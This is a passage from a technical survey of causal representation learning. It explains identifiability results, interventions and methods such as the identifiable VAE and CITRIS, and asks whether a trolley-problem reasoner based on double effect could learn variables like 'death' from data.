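Both new variables have variance 1, their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and together they follow the same distribution as z₁ and z₂. A decoder that first rotates them back, using z₁ = (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and z₂ = (w₂ − w₁)/√2, produces the same images with the same probabilities. The two models fit equally well and their variables are equally independent, so no amount of film of this kind could show which pair is right.

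The pairs (z₁, z₂) and (w₁, w₂) are very different as causal variables. If the trolley moves from z₁ = 1 to z₁ = 0 while z₂ stays at 1, then w₁ falls from 0 to −0.71 and w₂ falls from 1.41 to 0.71. An intervention that changed only w₁ would have to move the trolley and alter the daylight at once. Here the data do not even determine what the variables are, whereas in the previous two-variable example of failed identifiability they left an arrow undetermined.

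Hyvärinen and Pajunen had proved in 1999 that this problem is general. They studied nonlinear independent component analysis, which is meant to recover independent signals, such as the voices of several people talking at once, from recordings that mix them in an unknown way. If the mixing can be any nonlinear function, knowing that the signals are independent is not enough to recover them.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, gave a version for disentanglement. For any two or more independent factors with a density, there are infinitely many invertible transformations that leave their distribution unchanged and make every new coordinate depend on every old factor. The proof extends the rotation to factors that do not follow a bell curve:

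1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the value at that percentile of a standard bell curve.
3. Rotate the resulting list so that every coordinate mixes all the others.
4. Reverse the second step and then the first.

The final list has the same distribution as the original, and infinitely many rotations give this result. A method that uses only the images cannot distinguish the original factors from their mixtures, so it must be wrong about at least one of two models that fit the images equally well.

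The theorem covers arbitrary models and data. Locatello and colleagues point out that real images might have structure that a suitable method could exploit to achieve disentanglement in practice, so they tested this possibility.

### The 2019 experiment

Locatello and colleagues (2019) trained six variants of the variational autoencoder on seven sets of simple images, including flat shapes, toy objects and cars. They used six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each combination, which gave more than 12,000 models. The true factors were known, so they could score every model with six measures of disentanglement. One of these, the mutual information gap, compares how much information the two most informative coordinates hold about each true factor. A large gap means a single coordinate holds most of the information about that factor.

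The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting often scored higher than one with a good setting.

Locatello and colleagues also found no reliable way to identify the runs that happened to disentangle well without using labels, since neither reconstruction error nor any other score computed from images alone consistently tracked disentanglement. They then tried choosing the setting that scored best on one dataset and reusing it in new runs. With a new seed but the same data and measure, the chosen setting matched or beat a random model 80.7% of the time. The figure fell to 59.3% on a different dataset and to 54.9% when the measure changed too.

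Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably help a classifier learn from fewer examples either. The measures are also open to question, because the longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reports that a representation can count as disentangled by one measure but not by another.

These results come from the small networks and toy images of the time, and later architectures might do better. But the theorem holds regardless of network size or the number of images, so researchers turned to richer data and stronger assumptions.

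### What successful recovery leaves open

Even a successful method leaves the order and scale of the coordinates open. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, define the usual target, component-wise identifiability. If z₁, …, zₙ are the true variables and ẑ₁, …, ẑₙ the learned ones, there must be a reordering π and invertible functions ψ₁, …, ψₙ such that

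ẑⱼ = ψⱼ(z_π(j)) for every j

Each learned coordinate is then a continuous invertible function of exactly one true variable. For the trolley, ẑ₁ = z₂³ and ẑ₂ = −2z₁ would count as success, while the rotated pair w₁ and w₂ would not. A function of this kind either always rises or always falls, so the learned coordinate preserves or reverses the order of the true variable's values, but we cannot tell from its scale where an injury becomes a death.

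A weaker target is block identifiability. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, require the learned group of coordinates to contain all the information about a true group and no other information. In symbols, for a group of variables B,

ẑ_B = h(z_B), where h is invertible

The function h may mix the members of the group in any invertible way, so the rotated pair counts as a recovery of the block {position, brightness}. Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues use the same distinction in *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (2026) and stress that the recovered block must not mix in anything from outside it. A block containing both an action and its effect would satisfy the definition, but a double-effect reasoner would have no separate nodes for them.

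### Using time or class as a clue

One way to rule out the rotation is to record something else alongside each image, such as the time, a class label or the previous frame. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, call this extra variable u and replace the fixed prior p(z) with a prior p(z|u) that depends on u. The resulting model, which they call an identifiable VAE, is otherwise trained in almost the same way as an ordinary VAE.

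The trolley example shows why the clue helps. Suppose position and brightness both have variance 1 by day, but at night the variance of position rises to 4. The covariance of w₁ and w₂ is half the difference between the two variances, so it is zero by day and (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 at night. The rotated factors are therefore correlated at night, while the true factors are still independent, so requiring independence at each value of u rules out the rotation.

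If only the averages changed between day and night, the variances would stay equal and the rotation would go undetected. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that when the factors follow bell curves and only their averages change, some mixing between them always remains possible.

Their theorem has four main assumptions:

- Different values of z give different noise-free observations, and any noise is simply added to the observation.
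- Once u is known, the factors are independent of one another.
- Each factor's distribution belongs to the exponential family, a broad class that includes bell curves.
- The distributions change in enough different ways as u changes. With n factors and k changing parameters for each, this requires at least nk + 1 suitable values of u.

Three values of u can be enough for two factors whose variances change, while five factors with changing means and variances need at least eleven. Under the basic assumptions, the method recovers transformed versions of the factors up to a linear mixing. Mild further conditions usually remove the mixing, leaving only the order of the factors and a separate function applied to each one undetermined.

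Khemakhem and colleagues tested the method on artificial signals divided into 40 segments, with the segment number as u. They scored it by pairing each learned coordinate with a true factor and averaging the correlations, a measure called the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). With five factors, the identifiable VAE scored above 0.95. An ordinary variational autoencoder, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE trained on the same signals failed to recover the factors.

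The guarantee is for continuous quantities. Khemakhem and colleagues extended it to discrete observations but withdrew that claim after finding an error in the proof. Their simulations still suggest that a similar result may hold. Their latent factors are also continuous, whereas the lever, trolley and death variables at the junction are all yes-or-no.

### When one factor causes another

A larger problem for moral reasoning is the assumption that the factors are independent once u is known. In the junction model, someone on the side track dies half the time if the trolley goes that way and never if it does not. The trolley's route affects whether someone dies there, so the two variables remain dependent even when the time of day is known.

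An encoder that must produce independent coordinates will therefore tend to avoid this pair. It could instead use T, whether the trolley takes the side track, and P, whether somebody is standing there. T and P are independent, and they suffice to draw the scene because they determine the death, D := T × P. This representation is compact, accurate and disentangled, but the death has no coordinate of its own. A program that builds a causal graph over independent coordinates will also normally find no arrows between them.

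Independence does suit the outside influences in a structural causal model, such as B, S and P at the junction. Khemakhem and colleagues make use of this when the causal variables themselves are measured. Suppose x₁ causes x₂, with

- x₁ := f₁(n₁)
- x₂ := f₂(x₁, n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are independent outside influences. Their method treats n₁ and n₂ as the hidden factors and recovers them from x₁ and x₂. If x₁ turns out to be independent of one recovered influence while x₂ depends on both, the arrow runs from x₁ to x₂. Applied to brain scans of the hippocampus, this procedure produced a graph with two anatomically impossible links, both of which corresponded to indirect effects.

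So we can sometimes learn the direction of causation from passive data, if the assumptions hold and something like a time index is available. But the procedure starts with x₁ and x₂ already separated. If the data were video of the junction, someone would still have to work out, even after B, S and P were recovered, that "the trolley changed track" and "a person died" are events worth representing, and that the first leads to the second.

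### Several views of the same scene

Another way out requires no independence at all. If two recordings show the same state of the world but differ in irrelevant respects, whatever they have in common is a candidate for the variables of interest. von Kügelgen and colleagues call the shared part content, c, and the part that may change style, s. The two views are x = f(c, s) and x′ = f(c, s′), and an encoder g learns by minimizing

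E‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² − H(g(x))

The first term is small when the encoder gives both views the same output. The encoder could reduce this term to zero by giving every image the same output, but that would be useless. The entropy, H, prevents this because it is highest when the outputs spread evenly over the available range. The encoder therefore does best when it records everything both views share and nothing that varies between them.

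von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that an encoder minimizing this objective recovers the content as a block. They assume that f is smooth and invertible, that almost every combination of latent values has positive density, that the content never changes between views, and that every style variable sometimes does. The number of content variables must also be known. The content variables may cause one another and may cause the style, but changing the style must leave the content alone.

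In a simulation with five content variables and five style variables, the learned representation predicted the true content variables with a score of at least 0.98 in every setting, where 1 is perfect. Its score for style was 0.07 when all the variables were independent and 0.80 when content caused style. Knowing a cause helps to predict its effects, so the 0.80 need not mean that style leaked into the representation.

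In practice, the second view is often a cropped or recoloured copy of the first. Choosing these edits means choosing what the learner should ignore, which von Kügelgen and colleagues accept is arguably a weak form of supervision. They tested several edits on rendered pictures of seven kinds of object by trying to predict the kind from the learned representation. The score was 0.42 after training with colour changes alone and 1.00 when these were combined with small crops. They concluded that it can be hard to design an edit that leaves a specific factor untouched. At the junction, a crop that removed the side track from the frame would train the encoder to ignore the person standing there.

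Different sensors can separate the content into smaller pieces. In *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023) consider any number of views, such as a patient's X-ray, MRI scan and blood test, where each view depends on only some of the latent variables. They prove that the variables shared by any subset of two or more views can be recovered as a block.

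Suppose three recordings of the junction each capture two of three continuous quantities: the lever's angle, the trolley's path and the severity of an injury. One shows the lever and the trolley, another the trolley and the injured person, and the last the lever and the injured person. Each pair of recordings shares exactly one quantity, so each block contains only that quantity. The method would recover all three separately, even though the lever's angle affects the trolley's path and the path affects the injury. If the lever and the trolley appeared together in all three recordings, the method could not separate them, because every overlap would include both.

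The coordinates of an evenly spread representation are independent by definition. Yao and colleagues point out that a representation therefore cannot be both evenly spread and disentangled unless the true variables are independent. They solve this in theory by applying the objective's entropy term to a transformed copy of the representation. The copy can be evenly spread while the representation itself keeps the dependence between a cause and its effect.

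Their assumptions still fit the junction badly. They require almost every combination of latent values to have positive density, including a fatal injury on the side track while the trolley stays on the main line, which never occurs in the junction model. The theorem also recovers only the variables, not the arrows between them.

### Causal and ordinary representation learning

In recent work, Li and colleagues treat these methods as part of a larger family that learns representations by minimizing the sum of a task loss and a constraint. The task loss determines what information the representation must keep, and the constraint determines its structure. Tasks include rebuilding an image, predicting the next frame and matching two views. The β-VAE's pressure towards a fixed prior is a generic constraint, while they class the identifiable VAE's changing prior as a causal one.

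The video prediction example shows why training on a task alone may not be enough to disentangle variables. If every variable depends only on earlier moments, training a model to predict the next frame may lead it to track all the relevant variables. But variables can also affect one another within a single frame, as when one joint of a moving body constrains the next, and a model can then predict well from an entangled representation. A trolley accident filmed at an ordinary frame rate may pose the same problem if the impact and the injury first appear in the same frame.

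Li and colleagues then tested different tasks under the same causal constraint, using rendered scenes with known variables. The table compares three of the tasks. R² measures how much of the variation in the true variables the representation accounts for, and MCC measures how closely individual coordinates match individual variables.

| Task | Robot video: MCC | Robot video: R² | Ball on a slope: MCC | Ball on a slope: R² |
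|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Masked reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.88 |

Contrastive learning, which trains a model to pick out matching items from a set of candidates, did best in both settings. On the robot video, which has 57 latent variables, its MCC was still only 0.36 despite an R² of 0.92, because most of the information was present but spread across coordinates. A classifier could work well with such a representation, but a double-effect reasoner needs to intervene on one effect at a time.

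*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a single description of identifiable VAEs, nonlinear independent component analysis and much of causal representation learning. An observed attribute, such as a time, an environment or an intervention, changes the distribution of the latent concepts, and the concepts produce the data. The change in the concepts' log density from one attribute to another identifies them. In the trolley example, the change from day to night provides this contrast.

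Identifiability alone does not guarantee extrapolation. Two models may give the same results for every attribute in the data but different results for a new one, unless the assumptions ensure that the same relationships hold for it. A program that judges proposed acts will often face this situation.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the impossibility results to language models. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to break a model's internal activity into interpretable features, but an interpretable feature is not necessarily the unique or correct one. Joshi and colleagues argue that what anyone can identify depends on the variation available. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can recover them separately from those data alone. Likewise, in the loop version of the trolley problem, no method can separate the hit from the death using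 only recordings in which everyone the trolley hits dies.

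## Learning causal variables from interventions and changing environments

A learner could separate the hit from the death if some recordings showed a person who is hit and survives. We can wait for such cases or produce them, for example by padding the front of the trolley so that it hits people without killing them. Since 2022, researchers have proved theorems about which interventions a learner needs and what it can recover from them.

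The theorems assume different kinds of intervention. The definitions below follow Komanduri and colleagues, with injury severity as the example.

- A hard intervention fixes a variable at a constant. Nobody is ever hurt, whatever the trolley does.
- A perfect intervention cuts a variable off from its causes but may leave its value random. A lottery decides how badly the person is hurt.
- A soft intervention changes how a variable depends on its causes. The person wears a helmet, and the same blow does less damage.

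### Why a change in one mechanism reveals a variable

In a structural causal model with independent outside influences, the probability of a scene is a product with one factor for each variable:

p(z) = p(z₁ | causes of z₁) × … × p(zₙ | causes of zₙ)

An intervention on zᵢ replaces one factor and leaves the others alone. The learner sees only x, but it can compare the density of x with the intervention, p′, to the density without it, p. The mixing function stretches and squeezes the space in the same way in both datasets, so its contribution cancels:

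log p′(x) − log p(x) = log p′(zᵢ | causes of zᵢ) − log p(zᵢ | causes of zᵢ)

The learner can estimate the left-hand side from data. The right-hand side involves only the target of the intervention and its direct causes. In badly chosen coordinates, the same change involves more variables, so the learner can look for coordinates in which it involves only the target and its direct causes.

Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, give an example with the same latent equations as the earlier case in which passive data could not settle an arrow. Let z₂ be how hard a driver brakes and z₁ the force of the impact, both measured from their averages. Two sensors each record a mixture of them:

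- z₂ = e₂ and z₁ = −z₂ + e₁
- x₁ = −2z₁ + 2z₂ and x₂ = 2z₁ − z₂

As before, e₁ and e₂ are independent standard normal variables. Substitution gives x₁ = −2e₁ + 4e₂ and x₂ = 2e₁ − 3e₂, so a rival model whose latent variables are e₁ and e₂, with no arrow between them, fits the data equally well. Interventions can rule out this rival model.

1. Drivers start to brake more uniformly, and the variance of z₂ falls from 1 to ¼. Apart from a constant, the log density of the sensor readings changes by −1.5(x₁ + x₂)². Only one combination of the sensors appears, so x₁ + x₂ must be a latent variable with no latent causes. It is in fact z₂. But the rival survives, because its second variable is also z₂.

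2. Someone now sets the force of the impact at random, with variance 4, regardless of the braking. The sensors have variances 20 and 17 and covariance −18. Since z₁ no longer depends on z₂, the learner looks for a combination ax₁ + bx₂ that is uncorrelated with x₁ + x₂. Their covariance is 2a − b, which is zero for x₁ + 2x₂, and this is z₁ multiplied by 2. The rival's variable, e₁ = 1.5x₁ + 2x₂, has a covariance of 1, so the rival fails.

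3. In the original data, z₁ falls by one unit on average for each extra unit of z₂. The change in braking also altered the spread of the impacts, while the change in the impacts left the braking alone. The arrow therefore runs from braking to impact.

### One intervention for each variable

Squires and colleagues prove the general version for d latent variables with linear equations and linear mixing. One dataset without interventions and one perfect intervention on each latent variable are enough to recover the graph and the variables, up to their order and scale. The intervention targets can be unknown, and individual observations don't have to be matched across datasets. In the worst case, every latent variable needs an intervention, because if even one has none, a model with different arrows can fit all the data. In simulations with five latent and ten observed variables, the errors shrank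 as the number of samples rose from 2,500 to 250,000.

This argument works only with at least as many sensors as latent variables. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) removes that restriction when the noise is not normally distributed, but still assumes one perfect intervention on each latent variable.

With one soft intervention on each variable, the learner recovers only which variables lie upstream of which. That ordering would distinguish the loop case from the ordinary switch case, since the death lies upstream of the rescue only in the loop. However, the learner does not recover the variables themselves, so nobody could say which coordinate represented the death.

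Camera images are not linear mixtures of the latent variables. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) therefore allows any smooth mixing function that maps different latent values to different observations, but requires the latent variables to follow linear equations with Gaussian noise. One perfect intervention on each variable is again enough to recover the variables, the causal graph and the intervention targets.

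Buchholz and colleagues train a neural network to distinguish ordinary observations from those collected under an intervention. When the latent variables follow a linear Gaussian model, the best classifier is a quadratic function of them. They give the network's last layer this form, so the network can classify well only if its earlier layers compute the latent variables.

They tested the method on computer-drawn pictures of balls whose coordinates influenced one another. With five balls, the learned coordinates had a mean correlation of 0.94 with the true ones, compared with 0.31 for an ordinary variational autoencoder. With ten balls, the correlation was 0.89, but the learned graph had 11 errors on average, when the true graph had roughly 37 links. The method has since failed on real images. Even on simulated data, training often settled on a wrong answer unless the interventions shifted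 the average value of the variable they targeted.

What can be learned depends heavily on the type of intervention. If every intervention changes only the noise of a variable that has causes, any graph is compatible with the data. Buchholz and colleagues also have to exclude hard interventions, which hold a variable at a fixed value. The resulting dataset covers only a thin slice of the possible scenes, and a mixing function this flexible can fit that slice in too many ways.

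Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) rely on those interventions in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*. They assume the mixing function is a polynomial, and their proof has two steps.

1. Suppose the learned decoder is a polynomial of the same degree as the true mixing function. Then each learned coordinate must be a linear function of the true variables, plus a constant. With one variable and degree two, for instance, a learned coordinate that contained z² would have a square containing z⁴, which is more than the true mixing function can produce.

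2. Require one learned coordinate to stay constant throughout the dataset in which z₁ is fixed. A coordinate such as 3z₁ + z₂ would still vary with z₂. Only a coordinate that depends on z₁ alone can stay constant.

Ahuja and colleagues show that when the mixing function is a polynomial, setting a latent variable to a fixed value in one hard intervention is enough to recover that variable up to shift and scale. The latent variables may have almost any continuous distribution and any causal graph, even a cyclic one. For other mixing functions, the interventions must set each variable to many different values, and the recovery is only approximate.

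One theorem therefore requires hard interventions while another doesn't allow them, so anyone collecting data would have to decide beforehand what kind of mixing function and latent model to assume.

### Before-and-after pairs

The learner doesn't need to assume linear equations or polynomial mixing if it has images of the same scene before and after each intervention. In *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) assume pairs of images from before and after a perfect, random intervention on at most one variable. The other outside influences keep their values, so the second image shows what would have happened in the same case under that intervention. The pairs aren't labelled with the variable that changed, but every variable must be a target in some of them.

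They prove that two models produce the same pairs only if the models are identical apart from the order of the variables and a separate invertible function applied to each. The proof translates the variables of one model into those of the other. Pairs with the same target lie on a separate surface in the space of all pairs, so the translation must match each target in one model to a single target in the other. After a perfect intervention, the target's new value is independent of the earlier scene, so the translation of that value cannot depend on the earlier scene either. Each variable must therefore correspond to exactly one variable in the other model.

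Training was harder than the theorem suggests. Learning the variables is difficult without the graph, and vice versa. Models that searched for both at once could get stuck on a wrong graph. Brehmer and colleagues had more success with a network that represents the causal structure implicitly and yields a graph only after training. It found the right variables and links in images of a simulated robot arm operating causally connected light switches.

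The theorem covers only real-valued variables, although Brehmer and colleagues illustrate it with dominoes that are either standing or fallen. The pairs are also hard to obtain, and Buchholz and colleagues call such data unrealistic in many practical settings. Video taken just before and just after an action may approximate these pairs if nothing else changes in between.

*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) does not need matched images or equations of a fixed form. It assumes at least two different perfect interventions on each variable, and that the learner knows which datasets share a target. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* that this second assumption is strong, because if every intervention has a single target, knowing which datasets share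 a target amounts to knowing all the targets, apart from the names of the variables.

### Environments nobody designed

Most real changes are messier. A new tram model may alter the braking, the force of a collision and the view from the cab at once, without cutting any of them off from its causes. Ng and colleagues prove a result for such environments that allows any smooth invertible mixing function. The interventions can be soft or perfect and can have several targets, which the learner need not know. Each latent variable must be a nonlinear function of its causes plus Gaussian noise, or belong to a related class in which the size of the noise also varies.

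The method uses second derivatives of the log density to find which variables are linked. If ∂²log p(z)/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ is zero everywhere, then zᵢ and zⱼ are independent given all the other variables. This gives a network of links without directions, because the order of the two derivatives makes no difference. The method then uses third derivatives to find the directions. A variable with no effects enters the log density only through a term of the form −(z − f(causes))²/2σ², which is quadratic in z, so the third derivative of the log density with respect to z is zero. The learner can use this to find such a variable, read off its direct causes from the network, remove it and repeat.

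Score-based methods also work with derivatives, since the score is the gradient of the log density. An intervention changes the score only along the target and the target's direct causes. In the braking example, the first intervention changes the score by −3z₂ along z₂ and leaves it unchanged along z₁, but in the sensors' coordinates both components change. Burak Varıcı and colleagues look for an encoder that makes these changes affect as few coordinates as possible. According to the comparison by Ng and colleagues, this recovers the full graph from soft interventions when the latent equations are nonlinear and the mixing is linear, but only the upstream ordering when the latent equations can take any form.

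Neither approach fully separates the variables. A learned coordinate may still mix a variable with any direct cause that also directly affects everything the variable affects. If a variable has no effects, all its direct causes meet this condition, so the coordinate may mix it with all of them. In the continuous version of the junction, the method of Ng and colleagues would separate the lever's angle from the trolley's path, but the coordinate for the injury could still include the path. A reasoner that set this coordinate to "no injury" might also change the trolley's path.

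The environments must also differ in enough ways. By the count in the theorem, a chain of three variables needs 13 environments.

### Fewer environments, finite samples

Interventions on several variables at once can reduce the number of environments needed. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (Bing, Ninad and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three variables, in which Z₁ affects Z₂ and both affect Z₃. Each of three environments fixes a different pair, so only one variable still varies. If a matrix mixes the variables, all three resulting coordinates vary in every environment. Bing and colleagues prove that, under linear mixing, the coordinates with the fewest varying entries are the true variables, provided that no variable is always fixed together with the same other one.

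A well-chosen design needs only 2⌈log d⌉ environments for d variables. With base-2 logarithms, 1,000 variables would need 20 environments, compared with 1,000 when intervening on one variable at a time.

All these theorems describe what a learner could recover from unlimited data. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, prove how fast the error shrinks with a finite number of samples, again using a number of environments that grows only with the logarithm of d. The learner does not know the targets. It proceeds in four steps:

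1. In each environment, find the directions in which the observations vary. A fixed variable contributes none.
2. Compare the directions that different environments share, and work out from the overlaps which variables each environment fixed.
3. For each variable, take all the environments that left it free. They have one direction in common, which is the variable's column in the mixing matrix. Inverting this matrix gives the variables.
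4. Compare two datasets without interventions but with different noise levels to find the arrows.

With n samples, p observed quantities and at most r variables left free in an environment, the error in the mixing matrix is of order √(r log(pn)/n). Halving the error takes about four times as much data. The only earlier bound that Lee and colleagues know of, by Acartürk and colleagues in 2024, shrinks with the fourth root of n, so halving the error would take 16 times as much data.

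Recovering the graph also requires the strength of the weakest arrow to exceed a multiple of √(d² log(pn)/n), where d is the number of latent variables, p the number of observed quantities, and n the number of samples. With ten latent variables and 1,000 observed quantities, this expression is about 0.40 for 10,000 samples and 0.05 for a million. A moderate causal influence, including one that makes a harm a means to an end, could therefore go undetected in the smaller dataset.

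The guarantee also holds only if the mixing is linear and free of measurement noise, and the ratio between the two noise levels differs for every latent variable. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei, 2026) allows measurement noise, and its method estimated the latent variables more accurately than the alternatives on simulated data and on data modelled on a protein network. But the method takes the causal graph and the targets as given, and a double-effect reasoner needs the learner to supply that graph.

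The table sets out what the main theorems require. Except where it says otherwise, "variables" means recovery up to order and scale.

| Result | Latent variables | Mixing | Interventions | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One perfect intervention per variable | Variables and graph |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear, bell-curve noise | Smooth, invertible | One perfect intervention per variable, never a fixed value | Variables and graph |
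| Ahuja and colleagues | Almost any continuous | Polynomial | One fixed value per variable | Variables |
| Brehmer and colleagues | Nonlinear, real-valued | Smooth, invertible | Before-and-after pairs that cover every variable | Variables, each up to an invertible function, and graph |
| *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* | Nonlinear | Smooth, invertible | Two perfect interventions per variable, in known pairs | Variables, each up to an invertible function, and graph |
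| Ng and colleagues | Nonlinear, bell-curve noise | Smooth, invertible | Many environments, soft or perfect, any targets | Graph, and variables partly mixed with direct causes |
| Lee and colleagues | Linear | Linear, noiseless | About log d environments that fix several variables each | Variables and graph |

None of these rows covers a yes-or-no variable, such as death, under the kind of mixing a camera produces. Squires and colleagues describe work by Kivva and colleagues (2021) on learning discrete latent variables without interventions. This work assumes that no two latent variables affect exactly the same set of observed variables, but in a video, a hit and a death may well affect the same pixels. It also does not determine the direction of some causal arrows.

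### What stays the same across environments

If mechanisms are independent modules, as the 2021 programme assumes, a model that predicts an outcome from its measured direct causes keeps working under interventions on any variable except the outcome itself. Researchers have used this invariance to find causes among measured variables, and it would be useful if it also revealed latent variables.

Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, prove that minimizing the worst-case prediction error across environments is not enough to identify latent causes. They consider a directly recorded outcome Y and latent causes z that the learner sees only through x = g(z). The learner looks for an encoder and a predictor that together minimize the error in the worst environment. Even when the environments include every possible hard intervention on the causes, the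 data determine only the combination of encoder and predictor, not each one separately.

Suppose the recorded harm is the force of a blow plus the frailty of the victim, plus noise. An encoder could output the force and the frailty, and the predictor could add them. A second encoder could output their sum and their difference, and a predictor that used only the sum would make the same predictions in every environment. In general, the predictor can undo any invertible scrambling in the encoder. Requiring the predictor to be linear does not help much, because the second encoder could output the cube of the frailty instead of the difference, and the predictor would still be linear.

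This is not a problem if the aim is to predict harm reliably, but a system that predicts injuries correctly in every city might have no separate variable for any of the injuries' causes.

### Interventions on injuries and deaths

Bing, Wahl and colleagues note that interest in latent causal variables is growing in fields such as healthcare, where ethics can rule out controlled experiments. Yet most theorems showing that these variables can be identified require an intervention on every variable. Their examples come mainly from genes, cells and robots, so their implications for injuries and deaths have to be inferred.

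The braking example shows how much the requirement matters. After an intervention on how people brake, two models still fit the data, and one of them had no arrow between braking and the other variable. Only an intervention on the impact distinguished between them. Squires and colleagues observe that, with two variables, a single intervention on the effect is enough to identify both the intervention's target and the arrow, though apparently not the exact numbers. Experiments on the harm would therefore reveal more about that arrow than experiments on the act.

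One way around this is to record the harm separately, for example from hospital reports. A trial that varied only the braking would then show whether braking affects injuries, because nobody would have to identify injuries from the pixels. But a person would have supplied the effect variable, which causal representation learning was supposed to learn from the data.

Whether people must be hurt to collect the data depends on which theorem the learner relies on. Some interventions on harm are benign, such as keeping the person on the side track alive to distinguish the loop case from the switch case. Fixing the value at "unhurt" would meet the requirements of Ahuja and colleagues' theorem, and Lee and colleagues assume this kind of intervention too. The theorems of Squires, Buchholz and Brehmer require a random value, so some people would have to be hurt in the experiment.

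A safety net placed in front of the trolley as protection may also stop the trolley, which would change more than the injury. The net also appears in the picture. Most of these theorems assume that the mixing function is the same with and without the intervention, and a net that hides part of the track from the camera would break that assumption.

Natural variation can sometimes replace an experiment. Ahuja and colleagues note that their theorem also applies to ordinary data if someone selects the cases in which a variable has a particular value, such as images with the same background colour. Similarly, a researcher could select recordings in which nobody was hurt. But someone has to label the recordings first, and the selected cases can mislead a learner about the arrows. In the junction model, bystanders pull the lever in only about 35% of the recordings in which nobody happens to die,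 but they would pull it in half of the recordings if an intervention prevented every death.

Cities also differ in speed limits, vehicle designs and ambulance services, and each difference changes how collisions lead to injuries. These are soft interventions that people have carried out for good reasons. They suit the theorem of Ng and colleagues best, but a learner would need many cities whose differences were varied enough. Even then, the coordinate for injury could still mix it with its direct causes.

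A programmer can rerun a simulated scene with one variable changed, without hurting anyone, and so produce the pairs that Brehmer and colleagues require. But to simulate a death, the programmer must first write a variable for it and an equation for what causes it. A double-effect reasoner could take both directly from the simulator. Learning would add only the encoder, which finds those variables in images. Even then, a guarantee for rendered images does not carry over to a real camera with a different mixing function.

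The limit on extrapolation that Yi and colleagues describe also applies to simulations. Someone who has simulated collisions only at low speed needs a reason to believe that the learned relationships hold at high speed.

An agent's actions are also interventions, and the agent knows when it has acted, but it can directly change only what is within its reach.

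## Learning which variables an agent's actions change

When a robot pushes a cup in front of a camera, the next frame shows where the cup went. Since 2022, researchers have built several methods that learn from such recordings. These methods come closest to learning the action nodes that developers of double-effect reasoners write by hand. They differ in how much information about each action a person must supply.

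### When the targets are known

*CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) starts from video in which an intervention may occur at any time step. With each frame, the learner receives a list of zeros and ones, one for each causal variable, showing which variables the latest intervention targeted but not the values they were set to. The interventions may be soft. Each variable may depend on any variable in the previous frame but on no other variable in the same frame.

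Some variables need several numbers. An object's position takes three, and nobody may know the right count beforehand. CITRIS therefore gives the encoder more coordinates than it should need and learns an assignment, which places each coordinate either in the group for one causal variable or in a leftover group. A prior then predicts the next frame's coordinates group by group:

p(next z | current z, I) = p(group 0 | current z) × p(group 1 | current z, I₁) × … × p(group n | current z, Iₙ)

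Group 0 is the leftover group, and the prediction for group i uses only the entry Iᵢ. Suppose the encoder puts some information about a lamp's colour in the group for its position. An intervention on the colour will then change that group too, but the prior for the position has no information about such interventions, so it predicts badly. Training reduces these errors, which pushes the colour information out of the group.

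The method can't separate two variables if every intervention targets both or neither. It also recovers only the part of a variable that interventions change. In an example from Lippe and colleagues, a ball rolls around in one of two boxes, and an intervention moves it to the same spot in the other box. The group for the ball's position then records only which box it is in, and the leftover group records its place within the box. A track switch acts on a trolley similarly, changing its track but not its speed. With such interventions, CITRIS would learn a variable for the track alone, which T represents in the junction model.

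Lippe and colleagues tested CITRIS on rendered videos of objects with changing positions, rotations, colours and shapes. They measured how well each group of learned variables predicted its own causal variable (ideally an R² of 1) and how well it predicted any other (ideally 0). The best version scored 0.98 and 0.04, against 0.80 and 0.29 for an adapted identifiable VAE. On two shapes missing from the interventional training data, it scored 0.94 and 0.15. These scenes were artificial, however, and *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) reports that CITRIS failed to recover the known causes in a real light tunnel.

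A second test used the video game Pong, in which the score was a causal variable that no intervention targeted. CITRIS put the score in the leftover group, as the theory predicts. A death at the junction resembles the score, because it follows from what the agent does without anyone setting it directly. Unless some interventions targeted deaths, CITRIS would group them with everything else that no intervention targeted.

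Writing the target labels also takes a good deal of knowledge, because someone must first decide how many variables there are and which of them each intervention changes. In CITRIS, the labels then show which learned group represents which variable, such as the lever. Most identifiability theorems leave someone to work this out afterwards.

### Effects within one frame

A slow camera can break the assumption that effects take at least one frame to appear, because an impact and the resulting injury may first appear in the same frame. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), CITRIS fails to find the causal graph when this assumption is broken.

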